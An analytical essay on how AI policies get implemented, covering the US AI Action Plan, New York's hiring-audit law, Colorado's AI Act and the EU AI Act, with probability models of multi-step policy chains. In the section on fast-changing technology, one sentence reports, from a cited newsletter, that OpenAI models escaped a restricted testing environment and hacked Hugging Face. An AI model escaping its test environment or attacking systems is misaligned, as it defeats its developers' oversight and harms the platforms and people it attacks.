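In July 2025 the Trump administration published America's AI Action Plan, which recommends 103 actions to speed up innovation, build data centres and power supply, and strengthen the country's position abroad. The Wilson Center assessed each recommendation on public evidence as of 27 August 2026. It found that the administration had completed seven, partly implemented 54 and started work on nine. It could not verify the remaining 33.

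The review's overall verdict is favourable because 61 recommendations, or 59 percent, were at least partly implemented. Only 7 percent were complete, meaning only that an agency had produced the public document, programme or decision that the recommendation called for. The Wilson Center found much less evidence that these outputs had any effect.

The plan called for selling packages of American AI technology to other countries. The Department of Commerce set up an export programme and received 78 applications, but by the end of August it had not publicly named a winning package, and there was no public financing commitment for one. The Department of Energy had picked federal sites for data centres. At one of them, in South Carolina, the government had selected a company to negotiate a lease, but the negotiations, the permits and the safety and security reviews were still to come.

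Agencies did best where they could satisfy a recommendation by publishing something themselves. Progress was slower where the work depended on construction, money from Congress, coordination among agencies, or agreement with companies and foreign governments. The Wilson Center blames the slow construction on how hard it has become to build in America rather than on the administration. That may be fair to the officials, but a forecast still has to account for the difficulty.

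Evidence from other countries is thinner but points the same way. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries and jurisdictions across a range of policy areas, with data up to September 2025. Of these, 126 had made some commitment on responsible AI. Where a government had an active framework for a policy area, the index found evidence of implementation in 55 percent of cases, and in 45 percent in the Global South.

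### New York's law on hiring software

The steps so far were tasks for governments, but New York City's Local Law 144 also required private employers to act. The City Council passed it in 2021, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the rules after two rounds of comments and two postponements, and the law took effect in July 2023. It covers software that plays a decisive part in hiring or promotion. Employers that use such software must have an independent auditor test it every year for differences between sexes and between racial groups. They must also post the results and notify candidates.

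That autumn, 155 students at Cornell University searched for these documents as a job applicant might, spending up to half an hour on each of 391 employers. *Null Compliance* (2024), the resulting study, reports that 18 employers had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice to candidates, and 11 had posted both. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 (about 5 percent) had posted an audit.

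The other 95 percent did not necessarily break the law. The rules may not cover an employer whose staff give the software's score less weight than some other criterion, even if they cover a competitor with identical software, and each employer decides for itself whether it is covered. An employer with no published audit may use no such tool, may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have an audit that it prefers not to publish. The study's title is its term for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that fail to. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 replied that the law did not apply to them, and two sent audits that the students had missed.

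Some employers had a reason not to publish their audits, because an audit showing that one group did much worse than another could help someone sue them. In a companion study, auditors described clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. American regulators commonly treat it as a warning sign when a group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, and only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits fell below that threshold. The employers who published their audits may therefore have been mostly those whose results showed little disparity.

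Later searches found more audits. Metaxa and co-authors (2025) identified 116 that had become public by early November 2024. The compliance rate is still unknown because nobody knows how many audits there should have been.

The city was supposed to catch employers who ignored the law, and that step also went badly. The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's account of the findings, the department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and noted one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. The department relied on complaints from the public, but 75 percent of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring software never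 reached the department. It has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

Better enforcement would fix only part of this, because the law sets no limit on how biased a tool may be. An employer can publish an audit showing severe bias and still comply in full. If applicants do not find the audits or cannot act on them, the law's design would also be at fault.

### Voluntary commitments by AI companies

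In July 2023, seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, which included testing their models before release and protecting them from theft. Nine more companies joined over the following year. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was slightly more than half of the available points, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 83 percent.

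Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to copy it. They averaged 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Companies have good reasons not to publish security details, so the true figure is probably higher. The percentages are also points on a scale, so they don't show how many steps a company completed. A company with a score of 50 percent may have half fulfilled every promise, or kept some fully and ignored the rest.

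### Using these rates in a forecast

Even with measured completion rates for single steps, forecasts for a long chain remain very uncertain, because two defensible readings of the same evidence can produce very different estimates.

| Steps and who judged them | Stricter reading | Looser reading |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 order, first 90 days; Stanford HAI | Fully implemented: 11 of 21 (52%) | Implemented or in progress: 19 of 21 (90%) |
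| Plans from 35 large agencies; Stanford HAI | Posted by the deadline: 22 of 35 (63%) | Posted within weeks of it: 30 of 35 (86%) |
| Agencies' AI duties in 2023; GAO | Met all of them: 10 of 22 (45%) | Met at least some: 22 of 22 (100%) |
| AI Action Plan; Wilson Center | Complete: 7 of 103 (7%) | Complete, partial or in progress: 70 of 103 (68%) |
| Audits by employers hiring in New York; *Null Compliance* | Posted: 14 of 267 (5%) | Unknown, since employers judge whether the law applies |

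If ten independent steps each succeeded at the rates in the first row, the chance of completing all ten would be 0.0016 on the stricter reading and 0.37 on the looser one. This is not a sound way to forecast a real policy, but it shows how much the estimate depends on the definition of "done" chosen in advance. The stricter reading is usually right for a step on which later steps depend, since an agency cannot enforce a rule that is still in progress.

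Unverified steps may also have been completed. The Department of Homeland Security withheld details of its assessments of AI risks to critical infrastructure that could have helped an attacker if published. Some of the 33 unverified items in the Action Plan may be complete too. If the checkers made no mistakes, the verified rate is a minimum for the true rate. But checkers do make mistakes, and New York's department passed much material in which the Comptroller's staff saw problems.

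The steps in these studies are also an unusual selection. Most of the federal tasks went to a named agency that already had the legal power to do them, and many had a deadline of a few months. An agency can appoint an officer or publish a request for comment largely on its own. Proposals against structural AI risk also need steps that companies will oppose. Like the Oakland count, the records of orders and laws begin after a president has signed or a legislature has voted, so they contain no information about how often a proposal gets that far.

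Finally, most of the tasks ran in parallel. NAIRR could open even if the State Department held no visa interviews, and if half of such tasks succeed, the country gets half of the results. In a chain, later steps may never begin if an earlier one fails, so the share of parallel tasks completed does not give the probability of completing a sequence.

The compliance plans come closest to a sequence, and they show that multiplying the shares can give too low a result. The shares of the 42 agencies that had done each of the four things were 0.88, 0.60, 0.33 and 0.21. Their product is 0.037, which would mean that only one or two agencies had done all four. But if the nine agencies that explained how their safeguards worked had also done the other three things, the true share is 9 out of 42, or 0.21, almost six times as high.

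Multiplying each step's share of all 42 agencies gives the wrong result. The correct calculation uses the share of agencies that completed each step among those that had completed the previous one. If every agency that completed a step had also completed all the earlier ones, those shares are 37 of 42, 25 of 37, 14 of 25 and 9 of 14, and their product is 0.21. On that assumption, 64 percent of the agencies that had specified safeguards also explained them, three times the rate among all 42 agencies.

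## How the outcome of one step changes the next

The 64 percent is a *conditional probability*, the chance that a step succeeds given what happened at earlier steps. The exact rule for a chain multiplies probabilities of this kind. For three steps A, B and C, it is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The probability that two steps, A and B, both succeed is P(A) × P(B given A), whether or not the steps are connected. If they are independent, P(B given A) equals P(B), and the formula becomes P(A) × P(B), the multiplication that Pressman and Wildavsky used. Otherwise an analyst has to know how often B succeeds after A has succeeded, and few policy records show this.

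If we know only how often each step succeeds, the chance of completing every step can vary widely. Suppose many programmes each attempt ten steps, and 80 percent of them succeed at each step, so programmes fail at two steps on average. If a fifth of the programmes fail at every step, the other four-fifths complete all ten, and the chance of complete success is 0.8. If every programme instead fails at exactly two steps, the chance is zero.

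### A shared political climate

One common reason for dependence is that the same conditions affect many steps. In an invented example, the political climate favours a proposal half the time and is hostile the other half. Each of ten steps succeeds with a probability of 0.95 in the favourable climate and 0.65 in the hostile one, so the average is still 0.8. If the climate lasts for the whole chain, the chance of completing it is

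0.5 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.65¹⁰ = 0.306

| Result | Independent steps at 0.8 | Shared climate |
|---|---|---|
| All ten steps succeed | 0.107 | 0.306 |
| At least five steps fail | 0.033 | 0.124 |
| All ten steps fail | 0.0000001 | 0.000014 |
| Average number of successes | 8 | 8 |

When steps share a climate, complete success is almost three times as likely as with independent steps, but so is a very bad result, because successes are concentrated in some programmes and failures in others. About 60 percent of programmes in the favourable half finish, compared with about 1 percent in the hostile half. A shared climate therefore helps a proposal that needs every step to succeed but harms a plan that relies on backup routes, since one event can close them all.

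The gain shrinks if the political climate changes partway through the chain. If an election resets the climate at random after the fifth step, the chance of completing the chain falls from 0.31 to 0.20. If the climate reset before every step, the steps would be independent again and the chance would return to 0.107. A slow programme can therefore rely less on the goodwill it started with, as agencies found when President Trump rescinded Biden's AI order.

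No step in this example influences any other, but each outcome is evidence about the next. If the first step succeeds, the chance of success at the second rises from 0.80 to 0.83, because the success suggests that the climate is favourable. If the first step fails, the chance falls to 0.69. After nine successes, the tenth step has a 0.94 chance of success. The programme's managers cannot raise the chances of later steps by arranging an easy early success, because that would not change the climate.

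### Bowen's bandwagon

Bowen's 1982 critique also considered a bandwagon, in which each success helps cause the next. This is plausible where people prefer to join a programme that looks likely to go ahead, or where an official who refuses after a dozen colleagues have agreed will have to explain why. In her table, each success multiplies the chance of success at the next clearance by 71/70, so a chance of 0.8 becomes 0.811, then 0.823, and so on until it reaches 1.

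She reports that if the first clearance has a 0.8 chance, the chance of getting all 70 is 0.136, and only the first 18 are in doubt. If the first has a 0.9 chance, the chance of getting all 70 is 0.634, and only the first 8 are in doubt. If the clearances were independent, the chances of getting all 70 would be 0.00000016 and 0.0006. An exact calculation gives 0.154 for the 0.8 start, with 16 clearances in doubt, and 0.640 for the 0.9 start, with 8 in doubt. The small differences from her figures are probably due to rounding.

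Much of the improvement comes from letting the chance of clearance reach 1, after which more than 50 clearances are certain. If the chance stopped rising at 0.98, the exact totals would fall to 0.05 and 0.18. Oakland gives good reason to doubt that late steps become certain, since HEW's veto came late and World Airways went back on its hiring plan. The factor of 71/70 is also an assumption, so Alexander's objection that nobody had measured the probabilities applies here.

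### Which step to try first

Bowen advised managers to begin with the most promising clearances and to be persistent early. If failure is most likely in the first 8 or 18 steps, extra effort helps most there. Raising the probability of an early clearance from 0.8 to 0.9 multiplies the probability of completing the whole chain by 1.125, while raising a later one from 0.98 to 1 multiplies it by only about 1.02.

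The advice about order is harder to defend. If every success multiplies the remaining chances by the same factor, the overall chance of success is the same in any order, unless a step's chance would rise above 1 and has to be capped. Suppose a programme has two easy steps at 0.9 and a hard one at 0.3, and each success multiplies the remaining chances by 1.1. Starting with the easy steps gives an overall chance of 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.363, or 0.323. Starting with the hard step gives 0.3 × 0.99 × 1, or 0.297, because the last step's chance is capped at 1.

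Starting with the easy steps gains less than three percentage points here and takes much more work, because the managers will attempt an average of 2.8 steps before they finish or fail, compared with 1.6 if they start with the hard one. They should probably start with the hard step if they could spend the time saved on another proposal, but the small gain may be worth the extra work if this is the only proposal that matters to them.

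When the steps are independent, the time or money each one takes also matters. To waste as little as possible, managers should divide that amount by the step's chance of failure and start with the step that has the lowest result. For example, a new statute may be the step most likely to fail but take years to attempt, while a legal opinion that could also end the project takes a month, so it makes sense to get the legal opinion first. Some sequences are impossible, since an agency cannot write rules under a law that does not exist.

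### Colorado's AI Act

Success at one step can also make the next harder, because it shows opponents that a proposal is serious and gives them something definite to attack. In 2024 Colorado became the first American state with a broad law on AI in decisions about jobs, housing, loans and health care. The Senate passed it on 3 May and the House on 8 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). From 1 February 2026, developers of AI systems used in these decisions would have to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination.

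Governor Jared Polis signed the bill "with reservations" on 17 May and urged industry and others to "fine tune" it before it took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reports that some technology companies and trade groups had already asked for a veto. Within a month, Polis, attorney general Phil Weiser and state senator Robert Rodriguez, the bill's main sponsor, publicly promised to revise it.

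Rodriguez tried to do so in May 2025 with a bill that would have delayed the most demanding duties until 2027 and raised the threshold for exempting small firms from fewer than 50 workers to fewer than 100. The state's technology association still opposed it, and a Senate committee shelved the bill by five votes to two at Rodriguez's request (The Colorado Sun, 2025). The association's president had pointed out to the committee that Colorado was the only state with such a law. Virginia's governor had vetoed a similar bill, and a veto threat had stalled Connecticut's. These failures made Colorado's law harder to defend.

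Weiser (2025), who as attorney general would have to enforce the 2024 law, told the committee in *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* that the law had "unintended and problematic consequences" and recommended delaying it if legislators could not fix them in time.

Legislators tried again in August, in a six-day special session that Polis had called mainly to close a $750 million budget gap. A deal seemed close on Sunday night but had collapsed by Monday morning. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that legislators then simply moved the start date to 30 June 2026, and that most of the votes against the delay came from Democrats, some of whom complained that the technology lobby was bullying the legislature. More than 100 companies and organisations had hired about 150 lobbyists to influence the bill, according to an Axios Denver count quoted in Business Law Today's *Colorado's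 AI Act*. Before the session began, Axios' *Colorado debates AI law ahead of special session* (2025) reported that Rodriguez had come to believe opponents were just looking "to kill my policy".

The delay gave opponents time to go to court. Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued on 9 April 2026, more than two months after the law was originally due to take effect. The Justice Department moved to join the suit, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended differences in how their products affect racial groups and the sexes. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg links this intervention to a December 2025 executive order that created a federal task force to litigate over AI laws.

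On 27 April a federal magistrate judge suspended enforcement of the law until after a ruling on xAI's request to block it. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that Weiser had joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking to put the case on hold.

Legislators introduced a replacement on 1 May and passed it within two weeks, by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. Polis signed it on 14 May. From 1 January 2027, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) requires companies to tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them. After an unfavourable decision, companies must explain the system's role within 30 days, and the person can ask for a human to review the result. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days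 to correct a violation before suing.

The new law drops the duties to take reasonable steps against discrimination and to carry out regular risk assessments. Woodruff (2026), in *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says*, reports that the law came almost unchanged from a working group that Polis convened on the Colorado Chamber of Commerce's recommendation. Rodriguez also sponsored the new law, but told colleagues he was not happy that it was less comprehensive. He blamed technology companies' spending and the federal government's change of direction.

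Zweifel-Keegan (2026) wrote in *A view from DC* on 20 November that the 2024 law was "never implemented", and still gave 1 January 2027 as the start date for its narrower replacement. Pressure on the new law has continued. Crenshaw (2026), commenting for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for the duties to begin at least twelve months after the final rules. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations pressed for stronger rules. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May, in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), that xAI's suit could also delay the start.

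### How far enactment caused the opposition

Companies had already asked for a veto in 2024, so the bill's enactment did not create all of the resistance. The federal government changed hands in January 2025, which made the climate more hostile regardless of what Colorado had done. Polis had also signed on the understanding that legislators would revise the law, so his approval was a weaker success than enactment suggests. Nobody has published a comparison of the lobbying before and after the signing that would separate these causes.

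Still, some of the opposition could begin only once the bill became law, including the requests by xAI and the Justice Department for a court to block it. A fixed start date also gave companies that had ignored the bill in 2024 a reason to work out what it would cost them. The 20 months between signature and the original start date were meant to help companies prepare, but they also gave opponents a full legislative session and a special session to ask for changes.

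The size of this effect probably depends on the policy. *Preferred Policies When There is a Concern for Probability of Adoption* (Zeckhauser, 1981) treats a policy's chance of adoption as depending on who gains, who loses and by how much. The same reasoning applies after adoption. Colorado's law would have put definite costs on a fairly small number of companies, while its benefits would have gone to job applicants and borrowers who mostly did not know that software had been used to assess them. Proposals to slow automation would distribute costs and benefits similarly. Early successes are more likely to attract partners when the policy is a subsidy of the kind EDA offered.

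Even a slight effect of one step on the next matters over a long chain. In a programme of ten independent steps, each with a 0.9 chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.35. If the first step still has a 0.9 chance but each success makes the next step 71/70 times as likely to succeed as the one before, the overall chance is 0.64. If the factor is instead 69/70, because opponents organise a little more after each success, it is 0.18. These factors are invented for illustration. All three programmes look the same at the first step.

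Where success provokes opposition, collecting easy approvals first may be a mistake, because it warns opponents long before the hard step. It may be better to settle with the strongest opponents before enactment, though this can weaken the law. Business groups helped write Colorado's replacement law, which passed almost unanimously but dropped the requirement that companies prevent discrimination.

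### When estimates are too low or too high

Dependence between steps is central to Yudkowsky's multiple-stage fallacy, in which a long list of steps makes an estimate too low. He blamed over-cautious probabilities, failure to take earlier successes into account, and neglect of other ways to reach the same result. He thought Silver had probably pictured the Trump of August 2015 at every stage, rather than a candidate who had already survived the earlier ones. Giving the tenth step in the climate example a chance of 0.8 is the same mistake, because a programme that has passed nine steps has a 0.94 chance of passing the tenth.

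Ignoring other routes matters when an analyst lists the steps of one plan but wants to forecast a broader outcome. California's new privacy rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027. They apply to fewer companies than Colorado's law, and only to systems that substantially replace human judgement, but they too require notice before a business uses such a system. A 2024 estimate of the chance that any Americans would have this protection by 2027 would have been too low if it had multiplied only the probabilities of the steps in Colorado. However, the Californian rules are not a substitute for Colorado's law for people who live in Colorado.

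*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a post that uses AI takeover as an example, goes further than Yudkowsky. It argues that multiplying the probabilities of stages yields "systematically low answers", even when each probability is conditional on the earlier stages. Its author was about 75 percent confident in the post's claims. This may be true of the forecasts people usually make, but it does not follow from the method. Earlier successes can lower the chance that the next step succeeds, as they partly did in Colorado. An analyst who assumed in May 2024 that an enacted law would almost certainly take effect would have been too optimistic.

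Experiments on simple bets also suggest that people are too optimistic about chains of events. In 1973 the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel let people choose which of two events to bet on. The first was drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. The second was drawing red seven times in a row from a bag with 90 percent red marbles, returning the marble each time. Most people preferred the second bet, although its chance of success is 0.9⁷, or 0.48. They also preferred the first bet to drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag with 10 percent red marbles, although that chance is 0.52.

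Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this experiment in 1974 and suggested that people start from the chance of a single draw and adjust too little for the number of draws. They thought the same habit made people overconfident that plans with many steps would succeed. Fischhoff later found that people overestimate the chance of three independent events all happening, which fits this explanation.

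These experiments most closely resemble a policy whose steps are separate and all necessary, such as a treaty that ten unconnected parliaments must each ratify. Experiments with marbles leave out how people react to earlier outcomes, for example by joining the winning side or hiring lobbyists. Yudkowsky's warning applies most strongly where success at one step would be good evidence about the rest.

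An analyst can check for both mistakes by imagining, at each step, that all the earlier steps have just succeeded. There may then be more supporters and a more clearly favourable climate, which would justify a higher figure than the step's usual rate. But the same successes may have given a company its first strong reason to sue, in which case the figure should be lower.

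## Repeated attempts, delay and the European rules for high-risk AI

The calculations so far treat a refusal as final, but someone who hears no can often ask again. EDA went back to World Airways about its hiring promises for years, and Colorado's legislators needed three tries to replace their AI Act. Bowen's critique allowed for this kind of persistence. If a request succeeds with probability *p* and every request is independent of the others, all *k* requests fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

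1 − (1 − p)^k

The formula above corrects a misprint in Bowen's article. Under this formula, repeated attempts greatly improve poor odds. An actor who is as likely to refuse as to agree has a 0.999 probability of agreeing at least once in ten requests. If a programme needs 70 such clearances and its managers can request each one up to ten times, the probability of getting them all is about 0.93. The table uses the same even odds and two illustrative assumptions, that each request takes two weeks and that the managers deal with one actor at a time.

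| Requests allowed per clearance | Chance of getting one clearance | Chance of getting all 70 | Longest possible time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | under 10⁻²⁰ | 2.7 years |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.00009 | 8 years |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.11 | 13 years |
| 7 | 0.992 | 0.58 | 19 years |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.93 | 27 years |

In the worst case, managers would need ten requests for each of the 70 clearances, which would take 1,400 weeks, or more than 26 years. But they stop asking once an actor agrees. If each request has an even chance of success, they need two per clearance on average, and the whole programme would typically take a little over five years. If they could approach all 70 actors at once, the last agreement would come after about 15 weeks on average. Few programmes can do this, because many steps have to wait for earlier ones.

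### What a refusal reveals

The formula assumes that after nine refusals, a tenth request is as likely to succeed as the first. This assumption is reasonable if the refusals had temporary causes, such as a full calendar or a missing document, but poor if the actor has a lasting reason to refuse, as HEW had in Oakland.

Suppose half of all actors agree to any request with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, and the managers cannot tell them apart. The average chance on a first request is still 0.5. Ten requests will almost certainly get agreement from a willing actor but succeed with a reluctant one only 65 percent of the time, so the average chance per clearance is 0.83, rather than the 0.999 that independent attempts at even odds would give. The chance of completing all ten steps is 0.15 rather than 0.99.

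In this example, the first refusal raises the probability that the actor is reluctant from 0.5 to 0.9 and cuts the chance that the next request succeeds from 0.5 to 0.18. A second refusal has a smaller effect, cutting that chance to 0.11. After two refusals, managers should probably change the offer or look for a way round the actor instead of asking a third time. Some actors never agree. If one in ten never does, repeated requests cannot raise the average chance per clearance above 0.9, or the chance of completing ten steps above 0.35.

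Opponents can also keep trying to weaken a law, and they need to succeed only once. If each attempt has a 0.2 chance of success, the probability that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is 0.67. Opponents of Colorado's 2024 law had about five chances.

### Agreements that lapse

Repeated attempts take time, and early agreements have to last until the programme no longer depends on them. Officials move to other jobs, budgets run out and governments change. A change of government ended Biden's AI order.

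Suppose a programme needs ten agreements and reaches them at even intervals over four years. On average an agreement then has to last two years, which makes 20 agreement-years of waiting for the ten together. If agreements lapse at a steady rate of 5 percent a year, the chance that all ten still hold at the end is

e^(−0.05 × 20) = e^(−1) ≈ 0.37

where *e* is the base of the natural logarithm. Every actor in this example said yes, and the programme still fails more often than not.

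| Time taken to reach all ten agreements | All hold, 5 percent lapse per year | All hold, 20 percent lapse per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| 2 years | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| 4 years | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| 8 years | 0.14 | 0.0003 |

A longer chain is more likely to fail because it has more agreements that can lapse and usually takes longer to complete. If the interval between agreements stays the same, doubling their number quadruples the agreement-years. At the lower rate, the probability that all twenty agreements in an eight-year chain would hold is only 0.02.

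Lapses undo much of what persistence achieved. The programme with 70 clearances had a 0.93 chance of getting them all, in a little over five years. If each clearance lapsed at a rate of only 1 percent a year, the chance of holding all 70 at the end would be about 0.15. These figures are invented, and they understate the chance of success where managers can renew a lapsed agreement quickly or where an approval can no longer lapse, such as a building permit already used. But they show why a manager may do better to accept a somewhat weaker promise this month than to spend a year improving it.

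### Why delay costs more when the technology changes quickly

A hangar planned in 1966 would still have been useful in 1971. But officials base a rule for AI on what AI systems can do at the time, and that can change within months. Each new capability gives some of the parties a reason to reopen the agreement. If this raised the rate at which agreements lapse from 5 to 20 percent a year, managers would have to reach ten agreements in one year instead of four to keep about the same chance of success.

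A rule may also get through the process unchanged but no longer fit the problem. Legislators settled the text of the European Union's AI Act in 2024. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a restricted testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that the breach fell into a murky area for enforcement, because the Act generally exempts testing done before a model's release.

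Companies keep adopting AI during the delay. An employer that has dismissed its recruiters and bought screening software will resist a rule on such software more strongly than one still considering the purchase. For gradual disempowerment, this may be the most harmful effect of the delay, because institutions that have reorganised around AI cannot easily bring people back.

One benefit of delay is that it gives legislators time to learn. When the EU amended its AI Act in 2026, it added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. These "nudification" apps had spread since the original law was passed.

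### The European rules and the preparations they needed

The same amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, the part of the AI Act that depended on the longest chain. High-risk systems are those that can seriously affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, and AI components in robot-assisted surgery. The law divides high-risk systems into stand-alone systems, which it lists by use, and AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. Companies that develop either kind must manage its risks, document how it works and keep it under control.

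The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on a final text that entered into force on 1 August 2024. The duties for stand-alone systems were to begin two years later, on 2 August 2026, and those for products in August 2027. Several other bodies had to get ready in those two years.

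| Step | Original due date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Technical standards | April 2025, later August 2025 | First standard in October 2026, the rest still in development |
| Commission guidelines on what counts as high-risk | 2 February 2026 | Legislators cited late guidance when they postponed the rules |
| National authorities | 2 August 2025 | Complete in 9 of 27 countries by June 2026 |
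| Assessment bodies | In time for the companies' duties | Waiting on national authorities in many countries, with a temporary shortcut since July 2026 |
| Company compliance, stand-alone systems | 2 August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Company compliance, products | 2 August 2027 | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |
| Enforcement | From the same dates | Cannot start before the duties do |

The first four steps ran in parallel, but the system would work as planned only if all of them finished. If each independently had a 0.7 chance of being ready on time (an illustrative figure), the chance of all four being ready on time would be 0.24.

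### Standards and guidance

A technical standard turns a legal phrase such as "risk management" into a procedure that a company can follow and an inspector can check. Under the AI Act, authorities presume that a company complies with a requirement if it follows the matching harmonised standard, meaning one that the EU has recognised in its Official Journal. A company can comply without a standard, but it has to devise its own method and be ready to defend it.

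In May 2023, more than a year before the law's final text appeared, the Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write the standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the two organisations missed the first deadline of April 2025. In June 2025 the Commission moved the deadline to August, which they also missed. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, 18 months after the first deadline. The duties it was meant to explain would by then have applied for two months if legislators had not postponed them.

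The other standards are further behind. *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), a July status report by Denmark's national standards body, Danish Standards, lists four in public consultation, including those on risk management and cybersecurity. Experts were revising a fifth after its consultation. The drafts on bias and on data quality were not due to enter consultation until September. Danish Standards also expected the quality management standard that summer, which was too optimistic even though the forecast looked only a few months ahead and the member countries had already approved the text.

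The standards organisations had not refused the work. It took longer than the Commission allowed, and a new deadline two months away gave them almost no more time, so the repeated deadlines were only superficially like the repeated attempts in Bowen's model. The first deadline was also ambitious, because it fell only nine months after the publication of the law that the organisations had to interpret in the standards. Estimating the chance that a step like this succeeds requires knowing how long such work usually takes, which a simple success rate per attempt leaves out.

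The 2024 law gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, which a company must know before it can tell whether the rest of the rules apply to it. Other guidance has new deadlines that leave companies more time. Guidelines for manufacturers whose products fall under both the AI Act and an older safety law are due by 1 August 2027, a year before those manufacturers' duties begin. The Commission has also drafted a template for the assessment of effects on fundamental rights that some users of high-risk systems must carry out. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is taking comments on the template until 15 January 2027 and that the duty to carry out the assessment starts in December 2027.

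### Twenty-seven governments

Each member state had to name at least two kinds of authority by 2 August 2025. A *market surveillance authority* checks systems already on sale and can demand documents and impose fines. A *notifying authority* approves the private or public bodies that assess systems before sale. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, found that the European Commission's list of national contact points had entries for eight of the 27 countries in March 2026, seven months after the deadline. Some entries may not be final. The Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* uses an asterisk to mark contact points whose governments have yet to adopt the decision naming the authority.

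The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit organisation that works on AI risk, tracks these designations by country. On 17 June 2026 it classed the position as clear in nine countries, which had designated both kinds of authority. It was partly clear in 12, which had a bill, an announcement or only one of the two authorities, and unclear in the remaining six, which included Austria, Belgium and Greece. Counting only the clear cases, 33 percent of the countries had completed the designations more than ten months after the deadline. Including the partly clear cases would raise the figure to 78 percent, but some of those countries had only a draft law, which does not give an authority the power to impose fines.

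Each of the 27 steps was itself a small chain. Germany's cabinet adopted a bill in February 2026, and both chambers of parliament still had to pass it in June. Poland's lower house passed a bill on 11 June and sent it to the upper house. In some countries, the choice of structure added work. Cyprus gave every role to one commissioner, whereas the Netherlands proposed dividing the roles among ten existing regulators.

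The same 27 governments had all completed a related task by the June count. The Act required them to publish, by 2 November 2024, a list of the bodies that protect fundamental rights and may therefore ask for documents about high-risk systems. Most of these bodies, such as ombudsmen and data protection offices, already existed, so governments only had to list them. American agencies also did best with tasks of this kind.

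A newer survey, *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026), gives a more favourable picture. It mapped 72 bodies with duties under the Act as of 1 September across the 27 member states and three associated countries, including 41 market surveillance authorities and 28 notifying authorities. Only about 7 percent of the 30 countries, among them Bulgaria, still had no defined structure. Some governments may have acted over the summer, but the two sources also count differently. Cabas Arráiz describes the structure each country has chosen, and lists Austria and Belgium among those with one central authority, although neither had formally appointed one as of June. The June figures are still the latest count of countries that had designated both types of authority.

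The institute's classifications may be slightly generous. It classed Denmark as clear because a Danish law naming the authorities took effect in August 2025. A year later, *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), an article in the Danish newspaper B.T., reported that Denmark had not yet appointed a national supervisor and that people had no way to complain. This may be because the Danish law covered only the parts of the Act that applied first. If so, a country can designate its authorities and still have nobody responsible for a rule that has just taken effect.

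### Assessment, compliance and enforcement

Most companies can assess their own stand-alone systems. An outside body must assess some biometric systems, such as those that identify people from their faces, and AI in products that already need an outside safety check. Only a notifying authority can approve these bodies for work under the AI Act, so a country without such an authority cannot approve any.

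To get around this problem, the 2026 amendment allows bodies that already check medical devices, lifts and similar products under older laws to assess high-risk AI in those products for 18 months from 27 July 2026, on certain conditions. These bodies can also apply for full approval under both sets of rules with a single application. But the 18 months end in January 2028, about six months before the duties for products begin, and manufacturers whose systems have not been assessed by then will need a body with full approval.

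The postponement also gives companies more time to market systems that will be exempt from the rules. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), keeps an exemption for systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. If a company has sold one unit of a model before that date, it may keep selling identical units without extra certification. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. But a private employer could buy a hiring system in November 2027 and use it for years without its developer ever having to meet the new requirements.

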